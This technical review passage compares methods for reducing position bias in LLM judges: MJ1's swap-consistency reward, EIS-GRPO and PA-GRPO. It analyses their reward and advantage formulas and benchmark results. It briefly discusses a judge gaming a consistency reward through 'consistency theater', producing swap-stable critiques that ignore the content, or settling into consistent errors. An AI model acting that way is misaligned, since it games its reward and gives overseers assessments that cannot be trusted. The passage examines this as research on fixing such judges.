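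The reward has three parts. Correct formatting earns up to 0.2, a correct verdict earns 1 and consistency under a swap earns another 1. The swap works like this:

1. Take a finished output and exchange the two responses in the prompt.
2. Exchange the names A and B throughout the judge's descriptions, claims and checks.
3. Delete the final evaluation and the scores, and have the judge write them again.
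4. Give the consistency reward if the preference follows the response to its new place.

This takes less compute than judging the swapped pair from scratch, but it tests less. Suppose the judge describes whichever image comes first more generously. The swap moves that description along with the image, so the new verdict may well agree with the old one and earn the reward. If the judge had started again in the new order, it might have described the other image more generously and changed its verdict. The reward can therefore miss a bias that enters before the scoring stage, though it can detect one that enters during scoring. Kumar and colleagues also don't make clear whether the judge earns the consistency point when it picks the same wrong image in both orders.

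*MJ1* reports that before this reward was introduced, the judge picked response A about twice as often as response B, although the correct answers were balanced. Afterwards it picked the two nearly equally often. This is good evidence that the judge's average preference for A shrank, but *MJ1* doesn't report how often the trained judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped, or its consistent accuracy.

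On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons, the trained judge scored 77.0%, up from 58.5% for its base model and just ahead of the much larger Gemini 3 Pro at 76.3%. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a version without the consistency reward to compare on the benchmark, so the gain could come from the fine-tuning, the accuracy reward or the fixed sequence of steps instead. On the untrained model, the sequence alone raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on visual reasoning.

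Kumar and colleagues also tested the untrained model with the correct images, with images from other examples and with a blank square. It chose the same response in both orders most often with the correct images and least often with the mismatched ones. Consistency therefore partly reflects whether the judge's descriptions fit the responses. They acknowledge that a judge could still learn what they call "consistency theater", producing coherent critiques that stay consistent when the responses are swapped but don't depend on the images.

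## Comparing both orders within one training group

*J1* connects the two orders of a pair through the reward. *J4R*, a Salesforce paper from the July 2026 ACL conference, leaves the reward unchanged and connects them through the advantage. Xu, Zhou and colleagues wanted to fix the inconsistency they had found in earlier judges on reasoning tasks. They point out that including both orders in the training data doesn't link them, because GRPO still treats the two prompts as unrelated questions.

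### Equivalent Initial State GRPO

They call their algorithm Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO. The prompt is the "initial state" from which the judge starts writing, and the two orders are equivalent because they contain the same question and answers. For each pair, it works like this:

1. Write two prompts, one with the better answer first and one with it second.
2. Sample half of the group's G outputs from each prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues used G = 32, so each order got 16.
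3. Give each output the usual reward for a correct verdict and correct formatting.
4. Compare each output with all G outputs, then with the outputs from its own order, and add the two results.
5. Update the model on each output together with the prompt that produced it.

Output i in order ℓ, with reward R(i, ℓ), gets the advantage

A(i, ℓ) = (R(i, ℓ) − mean_all) / std_all + (R(i, ℓ) − mean_ℓ) / std_ℓ

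The first part, the pooled term, uses a mean and standard deviation computed over both orders, so it measures how well an output did relative to all the judge's outputs for the pair. The second part, the own-order term, is the ordinary GRPO advantage for that prompt.

Step 5 matters because the correct letter changes with the order. If "A" is correct in one prompt, "B" is correct in the other, so an update that mixed up the prompts would teach the wrong letter. Swapping the order doesn't separate position bias from label bias.

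EIS-GRPO needs no more outputs than ordinary GRPO. For a group of 32, ordinary GRPO samples all 32 outputs in one order, while EIS-GRPO splits them between the two orders.

### A judge that always picks the first answer

To see what the pooled term adds, suppose a judge gives four verdicts in each order and always picks the first answer. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Order | Rewards | Own-order term | Pooled term | Sum |
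| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer first | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Better answer second | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Within each order, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Ordinary GRPO therefore gives the judge no training signal from this pair, even though the judge is wrong every time the better answer comes second.

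The eight pooled rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The update now makes "A" more likely in the order where it is right and less likely in the order where it is wrong, which counters the judge's position bias.

### What pooling changes on average

The example makes pooling look more powerful than it is. A policy-gradient method like GRPO multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the output's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the output more likely. Over all the outputs a prompt could produce, these gradients average to zero, because the probabilities p(o) always sum to one:

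Σ p(o) × ∇log p(o) = ∇ Σ p(o) = ∇1 = 0

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) uses this standard result to show that subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt leaves the expected update unchanged. The pooled mean includes the output's own reward, so it isn't quite a constant, but this only shrinks the expected update slightly.

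Suppose the judge is right 5% of the time when the better answer comes second. In a group of four, all the verdicts are wrong 81% of the time, and ordinary GRPO gets no signal from those groups. It makes up for this in the other 19%, where a rare correct verdict gets a large advantage. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the average push on the log-odds of the right verdict is 0.036 per output with the own-order mean and 0.042 with the pooled mean, so pooling mostly spreads the same signal over more groups. If the judge never produced the right verdict, the expected update in that order would be zero under either method, whatever the advantages were.

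This spreading could still help when training is short. It matters less with the 16 outputs per order that Xu, Zhou and colleagues used, because all 16 would be wrong in only 44% of groups for the same judge.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction of the update. For the judge that is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second, the rewards have standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.49. Ordinary GRPO therefore magnifies the advantages in the easier first order more than twice as much. Reinforcing correct verdicts in that order raises the position term b, because the correct answer is also the first one. The pooled term divides both orders by the same number, so the harder order, where reinforcing correct verdicts lowers b, has more influence.

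In the two-number model with large groups, ordinary GRPO initially lowers this judge's position bias b by 0.38 for each unit it raises the content preference q. The pooled term alone lowers b by 0.67 per unit of q, and the full EIS-GRPO advantage lowers it by 0.52. EIS-GRPO should therefore reduce position bias more strongly than ordinary GRPO, as its designers intended, though largely because it weights the two orders differently.

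But the reward still depends only on accuracy, so unlike *J1*'s both-orders reward, it doesn't on average weaken position bias where the judge is guessing or prefers the worse answer. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* later adds a consistency reward to the pooled comparison.

Any benefit from EIS-GRPO is unlikely to come from less noisy updates. Ignoring the standard deviations, adding the two terms amounts to comparing each reward with the midpoint between the pooled mean and the own-order mean. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives the mixture of such means that best estimates each prompt's expected reward, which reduces noise. For the same judge with 16 outputs per order, its formula would give the pooled mean a weight of about 6%, compared with 50% in EIS-GRPO.

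### ReasoningJudgeBench

Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, which contains knowledge questions, maths, code and logic puzzles. They also tested it on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which they built to be larger and to cover more kinds of reasoning.

They took questions with known answers from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o answer each one 20 times. They then paired the correct and incorrect answers that were closest in length, so that length would be of little help in telling which was correct. GPT-4o produced only 15 usable pairs from recent competition maths, so they added answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The 1,483 pairs fall into four groups: 598 on multi-step reasoning, 260 on maths, 300 on specialist subjects and 325 on "everyday" reasoning, such as cause and effect.

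About a fifth of the pairs (289) come from ReClor, a reading-comprehension dataset. Part of the judges' training data came from ReClor's training questions. The test questions are different, but the shared source may favour these judges over ones trained on other data. It doesn't affect comparisons between training methods that used the same data.

### Balanced data, duplicated data and pooling

The main experiment extends the controlled test on CompassJudger-7B and uses the same training pairs. The "balanced" run is the plain GRPO run from that test, with one order per pair. In the "duplicated" run, both orders appear as separate prompts. Training time is relative to EIS-GRPO, and the other figures are percentages.

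| Training | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, flips | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, flips | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1 | 31.1 | 37.7 | 31.4 | – |
| GRPO, balanced, 32 outputs per prompt | 52.0 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 24.5 | 1 |
| GRPO, duplicated, 16 per prompt | 51.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 | 28.4 | 1 |
| GRPO, duplicated, 32 per prompt | 51.7 | 22.3 | 42.0 | 22.1 | 2 |
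| Pooled term only | 49.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 31.4 | 1 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 18.9 | 45.0 | 19.5 | 1 |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure, with consistency of 81.1% on JudgeBench and 80.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. It also beat training on duplicated data, even when that training ran twice as long. Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe its JudgeBench results as 9.4% better than balanced data and 11.2% better than duplicated data with equal compute. These are relative gains, equivalent to 4.9 and 5.7 percentage points.

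The lead over balanced data is 17 pairs on JudgeBench and 55 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The second lead is too large for the choice of test questions to explain, but Xu, Zhou and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they trained the same judge again.

Ordinary accuracy improved much less than consistent accuracy. On ReasoningJudgeBench, EIS-GRPO raised ordinary accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 54.8%. Per hundred pairs, it removed about twelve of the untrained judge's flips, making the judge right in both orders on about seven of those pairs and wrong in both on about five. That split is better than chance, but the judge mostly gained consistency.

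### Why neither term worked well alone

The duplicated version with 16 outputs per prompt is in effect EIS-GRPO without the pooled term, since it uses the same prompts and the same number of outputs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, this version gained 1.1 points over the untrained judge, the version with only the pooled term gained 0.3, and the version with both terms gained 7.4.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues explain the failure of the pooled term with an example. In one order, twelve outputs earn 1.5 and four earn 1. In the other, four earn 1 and twelve earn 0. The four best outputs in the weaker order get a pooled advantage of only 0.29, because many outputs in the stronger order scored higher. The own-order term adds 1.73 and restores the encouragement. (Their appendix prints 1.73 as the pooled value too, but their total of 2.02 shows that it should be 0.29.)

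This can't be the whole explanation. The pooled term also discourages the twelve worst outputs more strongly, with an advantage of −1.23 instead of −0.58, and making those less likely makes the good ones more likely. The pooled-only judge also ended within 0.6 points of its starting scores on all four measures, which suggests that training hardly changed it rather than making it worse. Noisy updates or a fault in that single run could be the reason.

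Pooling alone doesn't always fail. In *MJ1*, Kumar and colleagues put 32 outputs and their 32 order-swapped copies into one group of 64 and subtracted a single pooled mean. Their image judge improved a lot, although its training also included fine-tuning and a consistency reward.

Adding the two terms may also have helped simply by acting like a higher learning rate, since the sum is often about twice as large as either term. This effect would depend on the optimiser. Training ordinary GRPO with doubled advantages would test this explanation, but the study has no such run.

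The effect of group size is another reason for caution. These are the results for EIS-GRPO on ReasoningJudgeBench:

| Outputs per pair | Consistent accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 40.9% | 74.9% |
| 24 | 40.7% | 72.5% |
| 32 | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 64 | 44.7% | 80.0% |

Xu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method needs a group large enough to contrast the two orders. But the formula doesn't predict a jump between 24 and 32 outputs with no gain below or above that range. EIS-GRPO with 16 or 24 outputs did slightly worse than balanced GRPO with 32. If scores can vary by four points between runs, much of the advantage over balanced data could be due to chance.

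### Comparisons with other judges

Xu, Zhou and colleagues state that their judge, J4R-7B, beats the next best judge of up to 14 billion parameters by 13% on JudgeBench and 9% on ReasoningJudgeBench. The first figure is a relative gain, equal to 6.6 points. The second doesn't match their results, in which RM-R1-14B scored 43.7% on ReasoningJudgeBench, 1.3 points (3%) behind J4R-7B. The 9% fits J4R-7B's lead in average score across JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and part of PPE.

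They also report that J4R-7B leads GPT-4o by 6.7% on that three-benchmark average, but their calculation seems to use GPT-4o-mini's ReasoningJudgeBench score by mistake. Using GPT-4o's own score raises its average from 47.2% to 48.8% and shrinks the lead to 1.6 points, or 3%. J4R-7B was ahead of GPT-4o on JudgeBench and slightly behind it on the other two benchmarks.

The method also improved a weaker model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.9% to 52.3% on JudgeBench, and its consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench rose from 58% to 74%. There is no ordinary GRPO run from the same model to compare this with. However, Zhou, Huang and colleagues brought Qwen2.5-7B to 53.4% on JudgeBench with a little imitation training and an accuracy-only reward, so a weak judge can make a similar gain without pooling. The two studies used different training data.

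J4R-7B's critiques average 270 tokens, while RM-R1-32B's average about 1,800. With the compute RM-R1-32B uses for one output, J4R-7B can produce about 30 and take a majority vote. Voting raised J4R-7B's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 56.9% to 64.9%, compared with 54.3% for RM-R1-32B. Majority voting can't remove a steady preference for one position, so some of J4R-7B's remaining flips were probably due to random sampling.

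Training on reasoning made J4R-7B worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long-form answers, but rose 2.7 points on summaries. Qwen2.5-7B improved on all three, so the loss seems to affect judges that were already good at chat. Without scores for ordinary GRPO on these tests, it's unclear whether pooling contributed to the loss.

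The same team later did better on ReasoningJudgeBench without comparing orders. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge called FARE-8B on 2.5 million examples, a third of them pairwise. For each prompt, they sampled four outputs from the judge, kept one correct output at random, if any, and fine-tuned the judge on it. FARE-8B scored 55.7% on JudgeBench, about the same as J4R-7B, and 51.1% on ReasoningJudgeBench, six points higher than J4R-7B. It had a newer base model and about 250 times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

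Xu, Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored 84.9% on JudgeBench and 79.6% on ReasoningJudgeBench. With a consistent accuracy of 79.6%, GPT-5 could have flipped its verdict on at most 20.4% of pairs, about the same share as J4R-7B flipped after EIS-GRPO.

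## Post-hoc and training-time methods tested on the same judges

Studies of post-hoc correction and studies of training have mostly used different judges and prompts, so their results are hard to compare. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (ACL, July 2026), Zheng, Yuan and colleagues tested both kinds of method on the same models. The post-hoc methods were PriDe, which subtracts an average preference for a letter; CalibraEval, which fits a correction curve; and UniBias, which switches off biased parts of the network. The training methods were plain GRPO; a new variant, Permutation-Aware GRPO (PA-GRPO); and PIF, a form of supervised fine-tuning that also teaches the model to reject wrong options under every letter.

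The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Four benchmarks tested pairwise judging and three used four-option exam questions. Every pair appeared in both orders, and every exam question appeared with its options in all 24 orders. The training pairs came from Chatbot Arena. Training results are averages over three runs.

### A reward for agreement

For each pair of answers, PA-GRPO samples eight outputs in each order and pools all 16 into one group when it calculates advantages. It has no second term comparing outputs within one order, as EIS-GRPO does. It also matches the outputs one to one across the two orders. A verdict earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus another 1 if its match prefers the same answer and −1 if not. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, the rewards are:

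| Outcome over the two orders | Reward for each verdict | Total | Total for accuracy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right in both | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Right in one | 0 and −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong in both | 0 and 0 | 0 | −2 |

A consistently wrong verdict scores higher than one that changes when the answers are swapped, although accuracy alone would rank it lower. An arbitrary rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, scores an average of 1 per verdict, while guessing averages 0 and always picking the first answer averages −1.

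The totals overstate the danger, though, because GRPO credits each output only with its own reward. If the judge is wrong in one order, its verdict in the other order earns 0 whether it is right or wrong. Changing that verdict from right to wrong would raise the matched output's reward from −2 to 0, but GRPO would not credit the changed output with that gain.

The balance depends on the weight of the consistency reward, which is 1 by default. This is how much more a right verdict earns than a wrong one:

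| Weight | If the matched verdict is right | If the matched verdict is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (accuracy only) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 |

At a weight of 1, a correct verdict gets a higher reward than an incorrect one only if the verdict in the other order is also correct. The same is true of *J1*'s both-orders reward, though the difference there is a quarter of the size, so on average the two should push a judge in the same direction. Unlike an accuracy-only reward, this gives the judge no incentive to correct a verdict when it is also wrong in the other order. Training favours repeating an error only when the weight is above 1.

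### Results for Llama

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the judging benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | MT-Bench, consistency | MT-Bench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, consistency | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, answering directly | 25.2 | 22.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 68.2 | 58.0 | 48.5 | 17.1 |
| CalibraEval | 42.1 | 33.4 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
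| PriDe | 46.2 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| UniBias | 59.4 | 48.2 | 23.0 | 10.9 |
| PIF | 84.6 | 70.4 | 59.2 | 30.4 |
| Plain GRPO | 80.6 | 65.4 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| PA-GRPO | 88.0 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 32.4 |

All three corrections helped on MT-Bench, but training helped far more. On JudgeBench, all three lowered consistency, and PriDe and CalibraEval cut it by more than half.

That fall may not mean that the corrections did harm. The untrained judge's accuracy on JudgeBench was 35.0%, but every pair appears in both orders, so a judge that guessed or always chose the same position would score about 50%. If the judge gave no readable verdict on 30% of prompts and guessed on the rest, it would score about 35%. Pairs with no readable verdict in either order might then have counted as consistent errors. PriDe and CalibraEval compare the probabilities of "A" and "B", so they always produce a verdict, and accuracy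 with them was about 49%. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues don't report how many outputs were unreadable, so this explanation is only a guess.

(Some of the printed JudgeBench accuracies are doubtful in the other direction. PA-GRPO's is 57.1%, but consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate gives only 53.3%.)

The second row of the table matters because the main results compare an untrained judge that answers directly with a PA-GRPO judge that reasons first. Letting the untrained judge reason raised its consistency on MT-Bench by 43 points, more than any of the corrections did. PA-GRPO raised consistency there by about 20 points when both judges reasoned (68.2% to 88.0%) and by 60 points when neither did (25.2% to 85.5%). Training clearly worked, but the gap between 25.2% and 88.0% reflects both training and reasoning.

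PIF did better than plain GRPO on both of these benchmarks, which contrasts with the poor results for supervised fine-tuning in other studies. But PIF's results were erratic. On PreferenceBench, a set of 2,000 pairs with written grading criteria, the PIF-trained Llama was consistent on only 37.1% of pairs, compared with 85.1% after plain GRPO.

### Larger and stronger judges

The gaps shrink when the untrained judge is already consistent. This table compares consistency across the three models, using whichever post-hoc method scored highest in each row:

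| Judge and benchmark | Untrained | Best post-hoc method | Plain GRPO | PA-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25.2 | 59.4 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 56.3 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 34.8 | 23.0 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5 | 56.4 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

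For Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO was one point more consistent than plain GRPO on each benchmark, but its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 1.7 points lower. The study gives no spread between runs, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

No correction was reliably the best. UniBias was the strongest of the three for Llama on MT-Bench, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's consistency on all four judging benchmarks, including by 28 points on RewardBench. Disabling parts of a network, as UniBias does, can help one model and damage another.

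### How much plain GRPO achieved

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues found that plain GRPO raised consistency for all three models on all four judging benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it achieved almost nine-tenths of PA-GRPO's total gain for each model. Even when Llama is compared with its untrained version that reasons first, plain GRPO accounts for 12 of PA-GRPO's 20-point gain. These results fit poorly with their argument that plain GRPO suffers from "permutation-blindness" because it can reward a judge in a favourable order without penalising it for being inconsistent in the other.

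This is partly because, according to the appendix, the plain GRPO baseline trained on both orders of every pair as separate prompts, so a judge gained nothing by always picking the first answer.

The choice of training pairs probably helped too. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues kept only pairs on which the untrained Llama changed its verdict when the order changed. Order therefore decided the verdict on every pair, at least for Llama, so getting more of them right meant relying on content. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also trained with plain GRPO on both orders, but without such a filter, and saw much smaller gains. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues did not train on unfiltered pairs, which would have shown how much the filter contributed.

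The results also suggest that accuracy-only training can lower the position term b and not only strengthen the content preference q, which other training studies leave unresolved. The study reports the standard deviation of accuracy between pairs whose correct answer is "A" and those whose correct answer is "B". With two options, the accuracy gap between the two orders is twice this standard deviation. On MT-Bench, Llama's gap fell from 73 points to 7 after plain GRPO, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 59.6% to 75.7%. Together, these figures imply that b fell from about 2.2 to 0.2 in size, while q rose only from 1.0 to 1.1.

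So the average lean nearly disappeared. Some of that change may come from reasoning, since the untrained figure is for direct answers and the study doesn't report the same gap for the untrained judge when it reasons. The estimate also assumes b is the same for every pair, and this judge still changed its verdict on about 19% of pairs.

In one printed example of such a flip, the judges compared two answers to the question of why a healthy man called Thomas might go to the hospital every day, and why that question is interesting. The plain GRPO judge first preferred answer A for explaining in more detail why the question is interesting. After the swap, it chose the other answer, now called A, for its structure, even though it described the first answer as possibly more detailed. The PA-GRPO judge preferred the same answer both times.

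These large gains contrast with the 1.4 points that Liang and colleagues found for plain GRPO on Qwen3-4B. Much of the difference comes from the judges' starting accuracy. Liang and colleagues' untrained Qwen3-8B had a consistent accuracy of 54.3% on JudgeBench, while the same model started at 16.5% in the PA-GRPO experiment and reached 45.3% after training. Similarly, PA-GRPO brought Llama to 32.4%, almost exactly what Whitehouse and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B before any training.

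The studies use different prompts and may also use different JudgeBench pairs. But a judge that starts so far below the same model's scores elsewhere can improve a lot by learning to reason about a comparison and give a readable verdict. The studies agree more closely on Llama's final scores than on its gains. Liang and colleagues got 30.2% from plain GRPO and 33.4% from ConsistRM.

### Whether the reward produced consistent errors

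To separate the two parts of PA-GRPO, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues added each to plain GRPO alone. The table gives the share of pairs on which Llama was right in both orders, followed by the share on which it was wrong in both:

| Training | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 65.4 / 15.2 | 28.2 / 27.9 | 76.3 / 8.8 | 61.5 / 15.4 |
| With the consistency reward | 66.5 / 16.6 | 29.2 / 27.3 | 76.9 / 9.0 | 61.9 / 17.1 |
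| With pooled advantages | 67.8 / 16.4 | 30.5 / 24.9 | 77.8 / 8.6 | 61.1 / 17.6 |
| With both (PA-GRPO) | 71.7 / 16.3 | 32.4 / 25.9 | 79.8 / 7.4 | 62.3 / 20.4 |

On three of the benchmarks, the full PA-GRPO method mostly turned flips into correct verdicts, and on JudgeBench and PreferenceBench it also reduced consistent errors. On RewardBench, however, it removed about six flips per hundred pairs, and five of them became consistent errors. A developer who looked only at consistency would have seen a clear improvement, from 76.9% to 82.7%.

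The RewardBench result could arise because the consistency reward doesn't train the judge to correct errors it makes in both orders. When it reasoned first, the untrained Llama was wrong in both orders on 21.4% of pairs. Plain GRPO reduced that to 15.4%, while PA-GRPO left it at 20.4%. But pooling alone also produced more of these errors than plain GRPO, so the consistency reward can't be the only cause.

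Changing the weight of the consistency reward had little effect on the share of consistent errors. At weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the share was 20.4% each time on RewardBench, and 16.6%, 16.3% and 18.1% on MT-Bench. Only the highest weight favours repeating an error, which fits the rise on MT-Bench, but the rise is small. The training pairs excluded those that the untrained Llama got wrong in both orders, which may have limited the damage.

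In the ablation, training with pooled advantages alone raised consistent accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.4 points, whereas in *J4R* it left the judge almost unchanged. The failure in *J4R* is therefore more likely to have come from something specific to that run or set-up.

### Labels and order after training

In the standard test, swapping the answers changes both their places and their letters. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues also tested the PA-GRPO-trained Llama with only one of these changing at a time. In the label test, the answers stayed where they were and exchanged letters. In the order test, they changed places and kept their letters. These are the results for consistency:

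| Benchmark | Only labels change | Only order changes | Both change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 92.2 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 79.0 | 45.5 | 58.3 |
| PreferenceBench | 62.8 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.7 |

On JudgeBench, the trained judge changed its verdict on more than half the pairs when only the order changed. It had therefore learned to be much more consistent under the combined change than under a change of order alone.

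One possible reason is that the training prompts always called the first answer "A", so the reward acted only on the sum of the position bias and the label bias. A judge that favoured the first position and equally disfavoured the letter "A" would look unbiased in training, but would show both biases when position and label were varied separately.

Unfamiliar prompts may also contribute to the inconsistency. The order test and the label test both include prompts that list answer B before answer A, which never happened in training. If the judge sometimes calls the first answer "A" whatever its label, it will appear inconsistent in both tests. This would fit the PreferenceBench results, where consistency is low and nearly equal in the two tests. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also fell from 32.1% to 22.0% when only the labels changed, below the 25% expected from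 guessing. But confusion over letters can't easily explain the JudgeBench results, since it should lower consistency in both tests, and consistency there was 33 points higher in the label test than in the order test.

The study doesn't report this breakdown for the untrained Llama or after plain GRPO, so we can't tell how much PA-GRPO changed either bias. It also tested whether the training depended on the exact prompt. With a rewritten prompt that included an added instruction to ignore order and labels, the accuracy gap between the two orders changed by less than two points on each of the four judging benchmarks.

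### Whether the corrections only adjust the surface

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues say that methods like PriDe and CalibraEval "merely adjust surface-level probabilities" and don't correct the model's underlying misconceptions. The first part is literally true when the judge chooses between two answers. An uncorrected judge picks "A" when it gives "A" a probability above one half, and PriDe's fixed prior and CalibraEval's order-preserving curve only move that threshold.

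Moving the cut-off can remove an overall lean without removing many flips. The next table compares the accuracy gap between the two orders with the flip rate for Llama:

| Method | MT-Bench, gap in points | MT-Bench, flips | JudgeBench, gap in points | JudgeBench, flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, answering directly | 73 | 75% | 43 | 65% |
| PriDe | 16 | 54% | 21 | 84% |
| CalibraEval | 37 | 58% | 53 | 84% |
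| UniBias | 9 | 41% | 10 | 77% |
| Plain GRPO | 7 | 19% | 12 | 44% |
| PA-GRPO | 4 | 12% | 18 | 42% |

On MT-Bench, nearly all of the untrained judge's flips favored the same position. PriDe removed most of this overall bias, but the judge still flipped on 54% of pairs, now favoring the first position on some and the second on others. The two-number model predicts this result if the position term varies from pair to pair and the correction subtracts only its average. Training either reduced the bias on individual pairs as well or strengthened the judge's content preference enough to outweigh it.

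But a surface adjustment can help a lot if the judge, apart from its position bias, already favors the better answer. On PreferenceBench, the untrained Llama was consistent on only 22.6% of pairs but was right on 98% of those. PriDe raised its consistent accuracy from 22.1% to 66.2%, about three-quarters of the improvement that PA-GRPO achieved. On JudgeBench, the judge's consistent verdicts after correction were wrong slightly more often than right, so a new cut-off could recover almost nothing. The criticism of calibration is therefore fair for JudgeBench but much too strong for PreferenceBench.

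It is also unclear how well the corrections were tuned. PriDe made Llama more consistent than CalibraEval did on all four judging benchmarks, by 25 points on PreferenceBench. Li and colleagues had found the opposite for the same model on their own sets of pairs. Since both methods only choose a cut-off, CalibraEval's must have been badly placed on PreferenceBench. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues fitted both methods on "small" samples but don't say how large the samples were.

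### What the comparison leaves out

GRPO also trained the judges on the task itself, using human preferences from the Chatbot Arena pairs, while the post-hoc corrections use few labels or none. Training could therefore make a judge better at predicting which answers people prefer, as well as less sensitive to their order. Some of the gain in consistency after training may come from a stronger content preference rather than a weaker position bias.

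The comparison also omits the simplest correction, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues treated this averaging as a strong baseline when they introduced PriDe, a substitute designed to need less computation. With two answers, averaging requires only one extra call. The averaged verdict is the same whichever answer comes first, so a fair comparison with a trained judge should measure accuracy.

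The published results allow a rough estimate of how well averaging would do. If PriDe picks the same answer in both orders, averaging the log-odds must give that answer too. On PreferenceBench, this decides 66.2% of pairs correctly and 2.9% wrongly, leaving 30.9% undecided. Choosing at random for the undecided pairs would give an accuracy of about 82%. To match the 86.2% that PA-GRPO achieves with one call, averaging would have to get 65% of the undecided pairs right. On MT-Bench, where PriDe leaves 54% of pairs undecided, averaging would have to get 72% of them right to match PA-GRPO.

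Running this test on the untrained judges would help separate the two effects of training. If averaging brought an untrained judge close to the trained one's accuracy, most of the training gain would have come from removing sensitivity to order. If the untrained judge still fell well short, training must also have made the judge better at telling which answer was better.
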